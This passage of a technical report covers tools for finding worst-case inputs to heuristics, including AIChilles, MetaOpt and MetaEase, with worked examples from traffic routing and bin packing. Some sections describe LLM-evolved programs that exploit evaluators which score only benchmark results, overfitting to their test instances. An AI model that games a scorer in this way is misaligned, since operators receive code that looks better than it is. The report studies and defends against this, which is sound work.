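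Better language models may not remove the problem either. *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four evolution loops with ten models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini. One task was flow-shop scheduling, where every job must pass through a series of machines. On held-out synthetic instances, stronger models generally produced better heuristics. On the Taillard benchmark, which has different job sizes and numbers of machines, the trend reversed in all four loops. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at exploiting regularities in the synthetic instances. All ten models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the reversal may not hold for newer models.

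The search loop can matter as much as the model. With GPT-4.1-nano, FunSearch's heuristics for the travelling salesman problem (finding a short round trip through a set of cities) produced trips that averaged 13.9% longer than the best known on random maps. Its best heuristic averaged 21.6% longer on the TSPLIB benchmark, which contains real-world maps. EoH's corresponding figures were 13.1% and 11.4%, so it did no worse on TSPLIB. The maps differ in size and the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between the two loops is large.

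*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which reviews the use of such loops in computer systems research, recommends diverse test sets. Such sets would have exposed the Weibull rule, but they contain only instances that somebody thought to include.

### How AIChilles searches for regressions

AIChilles, built by Zhou and colleagues, searches for such instances automatically. It runs the human-written original P and the evolved program P′ on the same valid workload w (their word for an instance) and checks four conditions. In these conditions, q is solution quality, t is running time and m is peak memory, and a prime marks the evolved program's values.

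| Weakness | Condition on some valid workload w |
|---|---|
| Correctness | P′ crashes or returns an invalid result, and P does not |
| Running time | t′ > F_t × t |
| Memory | m′ > F_m × m |
| Solution quality | q′ < q |

The user sets the factors F_t and F_m. With F_t = 2, for instance, the evolved program fails if it takes more than twice as long as the original on even one valid workload.

The search has three steps.

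1. **Find out what a valid workload is.** This information is usually scattered through the evaluator's code. A parser first collects every constant, default value and literal argument that might be a workload parameter. An LLM agent then infers the permitted ranges and the rules that connect them, for example that each model must fit on one GPU. Without the parser, agents found very different sets of parameters from one attempt to the next. AIChilles tests the resulting workload generator on the original program and revises it if the original fails.
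2. **Search for one kind of weakness at a time.** Each of the four conditions gets its own agent and a quarter of the budget. The agent modifies earlier workloads to widen the difference between the two programs. A single agent given all four tasks tended to find one crash and then produce minor variations of it.
3. **Favour workloads that make the program behave differently.** AIChilles counts how often each line of the evolved program runs. It skips a workload whose counts resemble those of earlier ones, and for each type of behaviour it keeps the workload with the largest difference. Counting is better than recording which lines ran at all, because a slowdown often comes from the same loop running far more often.

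Afterwards, AIChilles finds the function that dominates the line counts for each bad workload. Workloads with the same dominant function and the same type of weakness count as one distinct weakness. This is a practical substitute for identifying the actual fault, but it depends on how the code is divided into functions, so two separate mistakes in one long function may be counted as one.

### The Prism case

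Prism places language models on a shared cluster of GPUs. Each GPU has a pressure score, the demand on its models divided by the memory it has left for their KV caches. A good placement keeps the highest pressure in the cluster low. The original 45-line program sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest current pressure among those that can hold it. For M models and G GPUs, this takes on the order of M × G steps.

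Zhou and colleagues examined two evolved versions, both written with Claude Opus 4.6. The OpenEvolve version has 66 lines. For every GPU that might take a model, it calculates the pressure after placement, then scans all other GPUs to see whether the new pressure would stand out. The extra scan raises the number of steps from the order of M × G to M × G², where M is the number of models and G is the number of GPUs. With 100 models, that means about 6,400 steps instead of 800 on 8 GPUs, and about 410,000 instead of 6,400 on 64 GPUs.

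The scan isn't necessary, because the highest pressure among the other GPUs is the same for every candidate except the GPU with the highest pressure. Finding the two highest pressures once per model would give the same answers in M × G steps. The evaluator scored only the quality and success of placements, so it didn't favour code that took fewer steps.

The 66-line version can also produce worse placements because it sorts models by demand multiplied by size. Suppose two GPUs have 80 GB each. A small model has a demand of 10 and takes 1 GB, and two large models each have a demand of 5 and take 10 GB.

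| Program | Order of placement | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | Highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Small, large, large | Small: 10/79 | Both large: 10/60 | 0.167 |
| Evolved | Large, large, small | Large and small: 15/69 | Large: 5/70 | 0.217 |

The evolved program places the most demanding model last, when both GPUs are already in use, which results in 30% higher pressure. Size has no role in placement order under the objective, but using it that way happened to help on the benchmark workloads.

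The other version, from a loop called Engram, has 456 lines and scored higher on those workloads. It tries many sorting orders and placement rules, and after each attempt it spends up to 25 rounds looking for models to swap between pairs of GPUs. This search slows down on larger clusters, since 8 GPUs form 28 pairs and 64 form 2,016. The program accepts only swaps that help immediately, so it can also get stuck in a placement that the simple original would have avoided. For a scheduler that must react to changing demand, the delay can matter more than the better score, since the cluster runs on an outdated placement until the program finishes.

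### Forty-nine weaknesses in 30 programs

The full experiment used the highest-scoring program from each of 30 combinations of five applications, three evolution loops and two LLMs (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6). Besides Prism, the applications were ordering database transactions, balancing load among the "experts" of a language model, sending data between clouds, and arranging database rows so that an LLM can reuse cached work.

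AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses, 25 of them in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality. All six Prism programs had at least one. AIChilles found none in the load balancer that GPT-5 produced with the AdaEvolve loop, but the transaction scheduler from the same setup had five weaknesses in running time and four in memory. That scheduler replaced a short sampling procedure with several search methods, and one of its loops reset its limit on attempts after every improvement.

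A single shortcut caused two faults in the load balancer that Opus 4.6 produced with AdaEvolve. The program's task is to create extra copies of busy experts. The original program adds one copy at a time and recalculates the load after each, while the evolved program picks a batch of up to 20 experts at once. When there are only 8 experts, it gets a list of 8, tries to read a ninth entry and crashes.

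Even when the shortcut doesn't crash, it can balance the load badly. Suppose four experts have loads of 12, 3, 2 and 1, and there is room for three more copies. The original gives all three to the busiest expert, which brings its load per copy down from 12 to 3. Assigning the copies in one batch gives one to each of the three busiest experts, so the highest load per copy only falls to 6.

Zhou and colleagues compared AIChilles with four other methods: random inputs, mutational fuzzing (which repeatedly alters promising inputs), property-based testing with the Hypothesis library, and a plain LLM agent with one prompt for everything. Each method had six hours, and the results are averages of five runs. AIChilles found more distinct weaknesses of every type. Its lead was smallest for crashes, which the simpler methods sometimes found too. On transaction scheduling, AIChilles found up to 12 weaknesses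 in running time, while no other method found more than 3 on any application. None of the other methods found any weaknesses in solution quality, which often depend on a particular combination of parameters.

The rival methods all received the workload parameters that AIChilles had worked out, so the comparison tests only the search. A tester who started fuzzing without those parameters would probably do worse. On Prism, AIChilles used 2.4 hours of processor time and $8.95 of LLM calls, compared with 1.2 hours and $10.24 for the plain agent and about six hours for each of the other methods.

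### Feeding the weaknesses back into evolution

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Opus 4.6. They first added a warning about all four types of weakness to the prompt. In a second experiment, AIChilles searched each new candidate for weaknesses for 100 iterations. If it found one, the candidate received a penalty, and the LLM received the workload and the type of weakness. The table gives the change in benchmark score relative to the human original.

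| Application | Ordinary evolution | With a warning | Weaknesses left despite the warning | With AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement (Prism) | +20% | +11% | Time, quality | 0% |
| Transaction scheduling | +50% | +17% | Time, memory | +4% |
| Expert load balancing | +12% | +9% | Time | +21% |
| Reuse of cached LLM work | +5% | +6% | Correctness | +3% |
| Transfer between clouds | About 0% | About 0% | Correctness | About 0% |

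The warning alone left at least one type of weakness in every application. When AIChilles was included in the loop, it found none in the final programs, but most of the gains shrank and the gain on Prism disappeared. This suggests much of the original improvement came from code that did worse on other workloads. The load balancing score, however, rose from 0.141 to 0.153. This single result may be luck, but it shows that a more robust program does not have to score lower.

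The clean result is limited evidence, because AIChilles was used both to select the programs and to test them. Evolution had selected programs in which AIChilles found no faults in 100 iterations, much as ordinary evolution selects programs that do well on the scoring set. A different search method might still find faults. The four conditions also favour cautious programs, because a copy of the original program would pass all of them, so falling back to the original is always safe.

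### Is the human original a fair reference?

The earlier program is the easiest of the four kinds of reference to obtain, and it suits an operator who is about to replace working code. It also makes the test concrete, because a failure is a specific workload on which the new program is slower or worse than the old one. Zhou and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram, who acknowledged that stronger evolution may exploit an evaluator that rewards only the benchmark score.

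The comparison favours the original program in some ways. AIChilles treats a workload on which the original fails as invalid, so an evolved program gets no credit for handling more inputs. The running-time condition also depends on a ratio. If the original takes 0.01 seconds and the evolved program takes 0.5 seconds, the evolved program is 50 times slower, but this hardly matters if it runs once an hour. An absolute time limit set by the operator would be a better test in that case.

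The quality comparison can miss inherited weaknesses, and a flawed evaluator can also make its results misleading. In the caching experiment by Dwivedula and colleagues, part of an apparent gain of 3% to 5.1% over a simple first-in, first-out rule came from under-reported memory use. Comparing quality on new workloads in the same simulator would reproduce that false advantage.

The solution-quality condition can flag a clear improvement as a regression. Sim and colleagues created 100 instances on which worst-fit beats best-fit, although best-fit is far better overall, so the condition would flag a switch from worst-fit to best-fit. The size of the loss and how often such inputs occur matter more than whether any exist. AIChilles measures the size of the loss but not how often such inputs occur, and it accepts any valid workload, however unusual. *RAISE* (2026), by contrast, limits the distribution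 its adversarial instances may come from.

The original human-written heuristic may be too weak a baseline for judging whether evolution was worthwhile. FunSearch's OR1 rule beats best-fit by about 2% on the distribution it was evolved for, but best-fit uses no information about item sizes. Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold heuristic does use this information, and it beats the evolved rule by 0.7% on the same distribution.

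## Finding the worst input with a mathematical model of the heuristic

AIChilles runs programs on one workload after another, so it can report the worst workload it has tried but cannot rule out a worse one. If someone writes the heuristic as equations and inequalities, a solver (general-purpose software for optimisation problems) can treat the instance as the unknown and search for the one with the largest gap. MetaOpt, which Namyar and colleagues built at Microsoft, works this way, and several later tools build on it or are compared with it. According to Microsoft's blog post *MetaOpt*, the work began in early 2022, when the company needed to analyse how it routed traffic on its own network.

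The problem fits on one line:

choose a permitted instance I that maximises H′(I) − H(I)

As before, H is the heuristic and H′ is the reference. The problem is difficult because both terms are results of computations. H′(I) is usually the value of the best possible solution for I, and H(I) often involves an optimisation too. Demand pinning, for example, uses an optimiser for its large demands.

### Demand pinning on five nodes

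Namyar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a network of five nodes and one-way links. The links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 100 units. A detour from 1 to 3 through nodes 4 and 5 can carry 50. The threshold is 50, so the heuristic pins every demand of 50 units or less to its shortest path.

| Demand | Size | Routed by demand pinning | Routed by the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
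| 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through node 2 | 50, through nodes 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The whole loss comes from the first decision, which pins the small demand to the path through node 2 and leaves only 50 units of capacity on each of the two large links. The optimiser then uses that capacity as well as it can, but it cannot move the pinned traffic to the empty detour. Each pinned unit occupies two links and so displaces two units of other traffic. The gap is 100 units, or 40% of what the optimal routing carries.

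If the small demand is d units, with d at most 50, the gap is 2d, so the worst size is the threshold itself, 50 units. At 51 units, the heuristic no longer pins the demand, so the optimiser sends 50 units along the detour and the gap is zero.

### Why a solver cannot take the problem directly

An ordinary solver accepts one list of unknowns, one list of constraints and one quantity to maximise. If a tester put the demands, the optimal routing and the heuristic's routing into those lists and maximised the difference between the two routings, the solver would enlarge the difference by giving the heuristic a poor routing. In the example, it would route the 50 pinned units and none of the other two demands, since no constraint requires the heuristic to carry them. This would give a gap of 200 units, which the real program never produces.

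*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes the general form of such problems. A leader makes a choice, anticipating that a follower will respond with whatever is best for its own objective. In MetaOpt, the leader picks the instance, and the heuristic and the optimum are the followers.

These two-level problems are NP-hard even when every formula is linear. One reason, given in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023), is that a follower can turn a continuous choice into a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower picks the largest y that satisfies y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. If the leader's constraints require y = 0, then x must be 0 or 1.

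The leader already maximises H′(I) − H(I), which pushes H′ as high as it can go, so the solver finds the optimal routing without extra constraints. Only the heuristic's side of the model needs them. By rewriting only that side, Namyar and colleagues cut one version of the demand-pinning model from about 3,600 constraints to 2,200.

### Rewriting two levels as one

The standard remedy is to replace the instruction "find the best solution" with constraints that only a best solution satisfies. In an example from Namyar and colleagues, the follower chooses a rectangle's width w and length ℓ to minimize w² + ℓ² while keeping the perimeter at least P, which the leader controls.

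For well-behaved convex problems, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions do the job. They add an unknown λ, which acts as a price on the perimeter requirement:

2(w + ℓ) ≥ P and λ ≥ 0

2w − 2λ = 0 and 2ℓ − 2λ = 0

λ(w + ℓ − P/2) = 0

The second line makes w and ℓ both equal to λ. The third requires that either λ is zero or the perimeter is exactly P. For P = 20, the only solution is w = ℓ = λ = 5. A 6 by 4 rectangle has the same perimeter but fails the second line, because λ would have to equal both 6 and 4. These lines contain no minimisation, so they can be added to the leader's constraints, and the solver then has a single-level problem.

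The third line is expensive, because every such either-or condition gives the solver two cases to explore. A common way to write it uses a variable b that is 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

λ ≤ M × b and w + ℓ − P/2 ≤ M × (1 − b)

If M is too small, these constraints exclude genuine responses by the follower, and the solver's answer may be wrong. An earlier paper claimed that no efficient general method can find a safe M unless P = NP. The 2023 paper shows that a safe M can be computed efficiently for linear two-level problems.

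MetaOpt can also use a second rewriting, the primal-dual form. For any price λ ≥ 0 and any permitted rectangle,

w² + ℓ² ≥ Pλ − 2λ²

which follows from (w − λ)² + (ℓ − λ)² ≥ 0 and the perimeter requirement. The two sides can be equal only for the best rectangle, so the rewriting simply demands equality. With P = 20, the right side never exceeds 50. The 5-by-5 square reaches 50, while the 6-by-4 rectangle gives 52 and no price can match it.

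This form still multiplies two unknowns, P and λ, which slows solvers down. Namyar and colleagues therefore let the leader choose P from only a few fixed values, such as 0, 10 and 20. The product then involves yes-or-no variables, so linear constraints can express it. For demand pinning, they allow each demand to be zero, the threshold or the maximum. The worst instance in the five-node example contains only these values, which suggests why the restriction works. On B4, a 12-node network, it changed the gap by only 4%.

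### Turning program code into constraints

The heuristic's own rules need translating as well. Demand pinning contains an if-statement: if demand d is at most the threshold T, send all of it along the shortest path. Since d is unknown, the solver can't simply execute the test. Two constraints take its place:

flow on all other paths ≤ max(M(d − T), 0)

d − flow on the shortest path ≤ max(M(d − T), 0)

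With d = T = 50, both right-hand sides are zero, which forces all 50 units onto the shortest path. With d = 60 and M = 1,000, both are 10,000, so the constraints have no effect.

The same model is wrong just above the threshold. With d = 50.01, the right-hand sides are 10, so the model forces at least 40.01 units onto the shortest path, although the real program pins nothing. On the five-node network, the model then has a gap of about 80 units where the program has none. A larger M narrows the range in which this happens, but very large constants cause numerical errors in solvers. For bigger problems, MetaOpt avoids M by using the fixed demand values. If a demand can only be 0, 50 or 100, the rule becomes "flow on the shortest path ≥ 50x", where x is 1 if the demand is 50 and 0 otherwise. MetaOpt has ready-made functions for common constructs, so users do not write these lines themselves.

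First-fit needs no KKT conditions, because it optimises nothing. It only needs constraints that have a single solution, the placement first-fit would make. MetaOpt lets an item go into bin j only if this fraction equals 1:

(1 if the item fits in bin j, otherwise 0, plus the number of earlier bins in which it does not fit) / j

In the four-item example, the first 51% item arrives when bin 1 is half full and bins 2 and 3 are empty. The fraction is 0 for bin 1, (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for bin 2 and (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3 for bin 3, so the item goes into bin 2. The example came from MetaOpt, according to Karimi and colleagues' paper on XPlain, a tool for describing whole regions of bad inputs.

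### Results on larger networks

On Cogentco, a network with 197 nodes and 486 links, MetaOpt found demands for which demand pinning had a gap of 33.9%. On four smaller networks, the gap ranged from 2.3% to 28.4%. These are percentages of total link capacity. By that measure, the gap in the five-node example is 29% instead of 40%. The optimum can't carry more traffic than the total link capacity, so the loss relative to the optimum is at least as large as the published figure.

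Real traffic is sparse and mostly local, so Namyar and colleagues repeated the search with large demands limited to nodes at most four hops apart. The share of node pairs with any traffic fell from 54% to 12%, but the gap only fell to 33.4%, so the loss does not require dense traffic. However, the search could still place small demands between distant nodes, and those demands cause the loss. The result also doesn't show how often traffic that causes this loss occurs in practice.

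The bad instances had many demands just below the threshold between nodes that are far apart. A demand pinned to a path of ten links uses capacity on all ten, which an optimal allocation could use for ten short demands. Namyar and colleagues therefore tried a modified heuristic that pins a small demand only if its shortest path is short enough. The table gives the largest gaps they found, with the threshold as a share of average link capacity.

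| Which small demands the heuristic pins | Gap with a 1% threshold | Gap with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Up to 8 hops | 7.8% | 32.6% |
| Up to 6 hops | 5.0% | 26.4% |
| Up to 4 hops | 1.4% | 5.2% |

The paper's headline 12.5-fold improvement comes from comparing the top and bottom of the 1% column. With a 5% threshold, the same change gives about a 6.5-fold improvement, and a limit of 8 hops gives almost none. The stricter limits also leave more demands to the optimiser, which makes the heuristic slower.

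Running demand pinning alongside a second routing heuristic, POP, helped much less. POP divides the demands randomly into groups and gives each group an equal share of every link. It seemed to fail on different traffic from demand pinning, so Namyar and colleagues modelled an operator who runs both and keeps the better result. This narrowed the gap by only 6%, because MetaOpt found traffic on which both heuristics do badly.

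The reference can also be another heuristic. In a test of two packet schedulers, SP-PIFO and AIFO, Namyar and colleagues counted how often an urgent packet ended up behind a less urgent one. MetaOpt found an 18-packet sequence on which AIFO had 37 such cases and SP-PIFO had 6. With the roles reversed, it found one on which SP-PIFO had 24 and AIFO had 11. A tester could compare an evolved program with its predecessor in the same way, searching in both directions to find inputs on which each one does better.

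### A packing rule that can need twice as many bins

MetaOpt also led to a new theorem about FFDSum, a version of first-fit decreasing for items with two dimensions, such as processor and memory. It sorts the items by the sum of their two sizes. The smallest instance in the proof by Namyar and colleagues has six items:

| Item | Processor | Memory | Bin in the optimal packing | Bin chosen by FFDSum |
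|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 91% | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6% | 48% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 7% | 47% | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1% | 53% | 1 | 3 |
| F | 3% | 51% | 2 | 4 |

The optimal packing fills both bins exactly. FFDSum puts C with A and D with B. Adding E to either bin would then raise its memory use to 101%, and adding F would raise its processor use to 101%. E and F don't fit together either, so FFDSum uses four bins.

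The last four items have the same sum, 54%, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties. FFDSum finds the optimal packing if it handles them in the order E, F, C, D. A test of a real implementation therefore needs to keep the items in the order in which the instance lists them.

Namyar and colleagues combined copies of this pattern with a similar one for three bins to prove that, for every optimal bin count above one, there is an input on which FFDSum uses at least twice that many bins. Earlier examples had only approached a factor of two as the optimum grew. When the optimum was four bins, the earlier construction needed 24 items to reach a factor of 1.5, while MetaOpt reached 2 with 12 items. People had to identify the pattern in the solver's examples and prove that it continues.

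### Found gaps and proven bounds

Any instance with a gap of g proves that the worst-case gap is at least g, but ruling out a larger one takes a separate argument. As a solver runs, it tracks the largest gap found so far and an upper bound that no instance can exceed, which it obtains from easier versions of the problem. The worst-case gap lies between these two numbers, so the solver has proved that its instance is the worst one only when they are equal.

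The worst input for the five-node network can be found by hand if only the three listed pairs of nodes exchange traffic. If the demand from 1 to 3 is over 50, the heuristic doesn't pin it. Pinning either of the other demands does no harm, since each has only one route, a single link. If the demand from 1 to 3 is at most 50, it uses at most 50 units of capacity on each of two links, so the other traffic loses at most 100 units in total. The example reaches 100, so it is the worst case for this network, threshold and set of node pairs.

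MetaOpt also tested ordinary first-fit decreasing on items whose optimal packing uses six bins. It found an instance where the heuristic uses eight bins and proved that no instance makes it use more, which agrees with a known theorem. But when Namyar and colleagues allowed at most 20 items, with sizes in steps of 5% of a bin, MetaOpt only found instances where the heuristic uses up to seven bins.

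By contrast, Namyar and colleagues call the 33.9% gap on Cogentco a lower bound, because their search took shortcuts that can miss the worst input. They stopped each optimisation after 20 minutes and allowed only a few values per demand. They also divided the network into ten clusters, searched for bad traffic within each, fixed those demands and then searched for bad traffic between pairs of clusters. They write that operators may need to over-provision by 33.9%, but an operator who did so could still run short of capacity under worse traffic. The improvement from the modified heuristic has the same limitation, because it compares two gaps found by search, and the true worst case is unknown for both.

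Even a closed bound holds only for the modelled problem, including the network, the threshold, the available paths and the largest permitted demand. It also depends more on the model being right than a found instance does. A tester can check a found instance by running the real program on it, which would expose the false 80-unit gap described above. No single run can confirm that larger gaps are impossible, so if the model leaves out something the program does, the proven bound may be wrong.

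### The need for a new model of every program

MetaOpt can handle a heuristic only if someone can express it as a convex optimisation or as a set of constraints. Some evolved programs would qualify. For example, a tester could model the if-statements in FunSearch's OR1 rule in much the same way as first-fit. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres is only one line long, but it is harder to model because it divides one unknown quantity by another. The 456-line Prism program would be harder still, since a model would have to reproduce all its rounds of swaps.

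Small changes to code can require a lot of modelling. *MetaEase*, which presents an analyser that works from source code rather than a mathematical model, gives the example of a heuristic that first routes the largest 20% of demands. Three short lines of code can select these demands, but a MetaOpt model has to encode the rank of every demand because the sizes are unknown. According to MIT EECS's *Method for stress-testing cloud computing algorithms helps avoid network failures*, writing such a model can take days.

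An LLM that writes the programs might also write the models. Karimi and colleagues considered this for Robusta, their system for repairing heuristics, but in 2025 they found that LLMs could not write these models without further help. They therefore generated bad instances only for the original heuristic and reused them for all its descendants. This improved the results, but traffic that exposes a flaw in demand pinning may not expose one introduced ten versions later. Newer LLMs may well do better, though someone would still have to check that each model matches its program.

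Even with a correct model for every candidate, the search would be slow. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, say such analysers take minutes to hours, even on small instances, while an evolution loop may have to evaluate thousands of candidates. At 20 minutes each, analysing the 2,000 candidates of an EoH run in sequence would take four weeks. Modelling only the final program is far more practical, and a few days of work may be worthwhile for code that will run a large network. But if the analysis leads to a repair, the repaired program needs a new model.

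## Finding bad inputs from source code or by running the program

A tester without a mathematical model can still run the heuristic and usually has its source code. Hill climbing, a simple search, only needs to run the heuristic. It starts from a random instance, makes a small change, recomputes the gap and keeps the change if the gap has grown. This often fails. *MetaEase* gives an example on a network with four nodes, links that carry 100 units each and five traffic demands. Hill climbing found no gap from four random starts, even after running for 20 minutes from each. From a fifth start that the researchers picked by hand, with one demand of 200 units and four of 1 unit, it reached a gap of 398.2 units in five minutes.

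The five-node network from the previous section shows how a search can stall like this. Demand pinning loses traffic there only if the demand from node 1 to node 3 is at most 50 units, the threshold for pinning it to its shortest path. If a tester draws each demand at random between 0 and 400 units, that demand is above 50 in seven out of eight starts. The gap is then zero and stays zero after almost any small change, so hill climbing can't tell which way to move. With four random starts, there is a 59% chance that all of them have this problem.

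Larger networks make a lucky start much less likely, because the worst traffic has many demands just below the threshold at once. The 12-node network B4 has 132 ordered pairs of nodes. In the *MetaEase* experiments, each demand could be up to twice the average link capacity, and the threshold was 5% of that capacity. A uniformly random demand falls below the threshold 2.5% of the time, so a random start has only about three pinned demands.

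Each step is also slow, because computing the gap requires the optimum.

### How MetaEase uses the source code

*Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026), presented at the networking conference NSDI, introduces MetaEase, which addresses both problems. The user supplies the heuristic's code in C and a mathematical model of the optimum. That model works for every heuristic for the same problem, so the user doesn't have to write a new one when the heuristic changes.

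The search follows the slope of the gap, which is the rate at which the gap changes as each number in the instance grows. Since the gap is a difference, its slope is one too:

slope of the gap = slope of the optimum − slope of the heuristic

MetaEase estimates the two parts separately, in four steps.

1. **Find starting inputs with symbolic execution.** A tool called KLEE runs the code with symbols in place of numbers. When it reaches a test such as "is d at most 50?", it follows both branches and records the condition for each. At the end of a path through the code, a constraint solver finds actual numbers that meet all the recorded conditions. Two independent tests give up to four paths, and KLEE produces one starting input for each path it completes.
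2. **Estimate the heuristic's slope by running it nearby.** MetaEase draws 100 inputs from a small box around the current one, with sides 1% as long as the input range. It runs the heuristic on those that follow the same code path. Then it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a smooth surface through the results, and reads the slope from that surface.
3. **Get the optimum's slope from its Lagrangian.** This formula adds a price for each constraint to the quantity that the optimum maximises. The prices give the slope, so MetaEase does not have to solve the whole problem again for every small change.
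4. **Move uphill without leaving the code path.** If the next input would take a different branch, MetaEase goes instead to one of the sampled inputs on the current path, choosing the one that lies most nearly in the uphill direction. It searches from all the starting inputs in parallel and reports the largest gap it has found.

For traffic, the Lagrangian in step 3 is

L = Σ fₖ + Σ λₖ(dₖ − fₖ) + Σ μₑ(cₑ − loadₑ)

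where fₖ is the traffic carried for demand dₖ, loadₑ is the traffic on link e and cₑ is that link's capacity. The prices λₖ and μₑ cannot be negative. If demand k grows by one unit, L grows by λₖ. At the optimum, λₖ is therefore the extra traffic that the network could carry if demand k were one unit larger. On a link with 100 units of capacity and a single demand of 80, this price is 1. If the demand is 120, the price is 0, because the link is already full.

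MetaEase saves time by approximating the Lagrange multipliers instead of solving for them exactly. In each round, it adjusts the flows slightly to increase the Lagrangian L, the multipliers slightly to decrease it, and the demands to widen the gap. These approximations are good enough to guide the search.

Suppose the search on the five-node network starts with demands of 40, 80 and 80 units. Demand pinning sends the 40 units through node 2, which leaves 60 units of capacity on each of the two large links. Demand pinning therefore carries 160 units in total, while the optimum carries 200.

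| Demand | Size | Slope of the optimum | Slope of the heuristic | Slope of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 40 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The heuristic's slope for the first demand is −1 because each extra pinned unit displaces two other units. All three demands should therefore grow. The first reaches the threshold at 50 units, and another step would reduce the gap to zero. MetaEase keeps the first demand pinned and raises the other two until they reach 100. The gap is then 100 units, the worst case for this network, as shown in the previous section.

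### What MetaEase found

Karimi and colleagues tested eight heuristics from five problem areas. Four route traffic, including one that is a neural network. The other four pack bins, fill a knapsack, match pairs of nodes in a graph and restore traffic after a fibre cut. In 88% of settings, MetaEase found a larger gap than random search, hill climbing and other black-box methods, which only run the program. It came second in the rest.

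The slides for the *MetaEase* talk compare it with MetaOpt, the solver-based analyser from the previous section, on two traffic heuristics. The table gives the largest gap MetaEase found as a percentage of the largest MetaOpt found, with the two tools taking similar time.

| Network | Demand pinning | POP |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 122% | 98% |
| B4 | 91% | 89% |
| Cogentco | 451% | 88% |
| SWAN | 99% | 91% |
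| Uninett2010 | 129% | 65% |

The 451% for Cogentco reflects how long MetaOpt ran more than how large a gap it can find. In an earlier draft of the *MetaEase* paper, MetaOpt ran eight hours longer than MetaEase on that network, and MetaEase found a gap only 91% as large as MetaOpt's. Neither tool had proved that its instance was the worst. MetaEase may be the better choice when a tester has only a few hours, but MetaOpt may do better if the tester already has a model and can wait.

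POP was harder for MetaEase because POP divides the demands at random and has no distinct code paths for KLEE to find. The search then falls back on random starting points. In the draft, MetaEase took 56 hours longer than MetaOpt on Uninett2010 and found a smaller gap.

The remaining traffic heuristic is closest to this report's subject because the slides describe it as LLM-generated. As described in the previous section, it routes the largest 20% of demands first and gives the others only the remaining capacity. Suppose four links in a row carry 100 units each. One demand of 101 units needs all four links, and four demands of 100 units need one link each. The heuristic routes the 101-unit demand first, which fills every link, so it carries 100 units while the optimum carries 400. If that demand were 99 units instead, the heuristic would route one of the 100-unit demands first and match the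 optimum.

On Abilene, MetaEase found a gap of 30% of total link capacity for this heuristic, while MetaOpt took up to four times as long and found a gap of 0.02%. Both found gaps of about 25% on B4. On Uninett2010 and Cogentco, MetaEase found gaps of 13% and 4%, and MetaOpt found none. MetaEase's instances prove that gaps exist on those two networks, so MetaOpt's failure to find them shows only that its solver ran out of time. Neither tool found a gap on SWAN, which doesn't prove that the heuristic is optimal there, although the draft calls it optimal.

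### How much the starting inputs matter

To find out how much KLEE contributes, Karimi and colleagues replaced its starting inputs with others and repeated the search on demand pinning. The draft gives the resulting gaps as percentages of total link capacity.

| Source of starting inputs | Abilene | B4 | SWAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code paths found by KLEE | 21.9% | 20.5% | 8.3% |
| Code paths plus hints from an operator | 21.9% | 21.3% | 8.3% |
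| 30 random inputs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

Following the gradient helps little from a poor starting point. When the same search started from random inputs, it found gaps about 40 times smaller. The hints were simple conditions that a bad input should meet, such as demand for a link exceeding its capacity. They barely changed the gaps but made the search 1.6 times faster on average.

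GPT-5 did worse than random numbers at finding bad inputs, even though it had the heuristic's code and a map of the network. Many of its demands were trivial or repeated the same idea. But this was a weak test of what an LLM can do, because the prompt asked for at least 8 to 10 samples and gave the model no chance to run them and learn from the results. AIChilles, which lets an agent revise its inputs over many rounds, gets much better results from the same kind of model.

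The estimated slopes matter mainly for speed. MetaEase took between half an hour and an hour on the three networks. A version that found the slopes of both the heuristic and the optimum by running them on nearby inputs took 23 to 26 hours.

### Where source-code analysis breaks down

The number of code paths can grow exponentially, a problem known as path explosion. Demand pinning compares every demand with the threshold, so the 132 demands on B4 allow up to 2¹³² paths. MetaEase varies only 16 demands at a time and holds the rest fixed, which leaves at most 65,536 paths per group. This makes the search feasible, but it can miss inputs that are bad only when many demands change together.

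Packing programs have the same problem even when the evolved part is short. A rule that can treat each item in one of three ways has up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) paths on 20 items. In the draft, MetaEase needed 60 hours for first-fit decreasing on 10 two-dimensional items and 78 hours on 20. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) describes analysing small units of code separately as a common remedy. A tester could easily do this with a FunSearch rule, but analysing a single call to the rule won't reveal damage that builds up over hundreds of placements.

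Packing also gives the search little gradient to follow. As long as first-fit decreasing stays on one code path, each item stays in the same bin, so the bin count doesn't change. The optimal count changes only by whole bins. All the guidance must come from the approximate multipliers in the Lagrangian, which have no guarantee for problems of this kind. Still, MetaEase did reasonably well on packing. In the six settings the slides report, the largest gap it found was between 66% and 250% of MetaOpt's.

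The programming language is a more practical obstacle. KLEE requires source code, which must be in C for MetaEase, whereas FunSearch and many of its successors evolve Python. Someone has to translate the program, and the translation may behave differently near a threshold, where the worst inputs tend to lie. Running the original Python program on every instance that MetaEase reports would catch false alarms, but not failures that the translation had removed.

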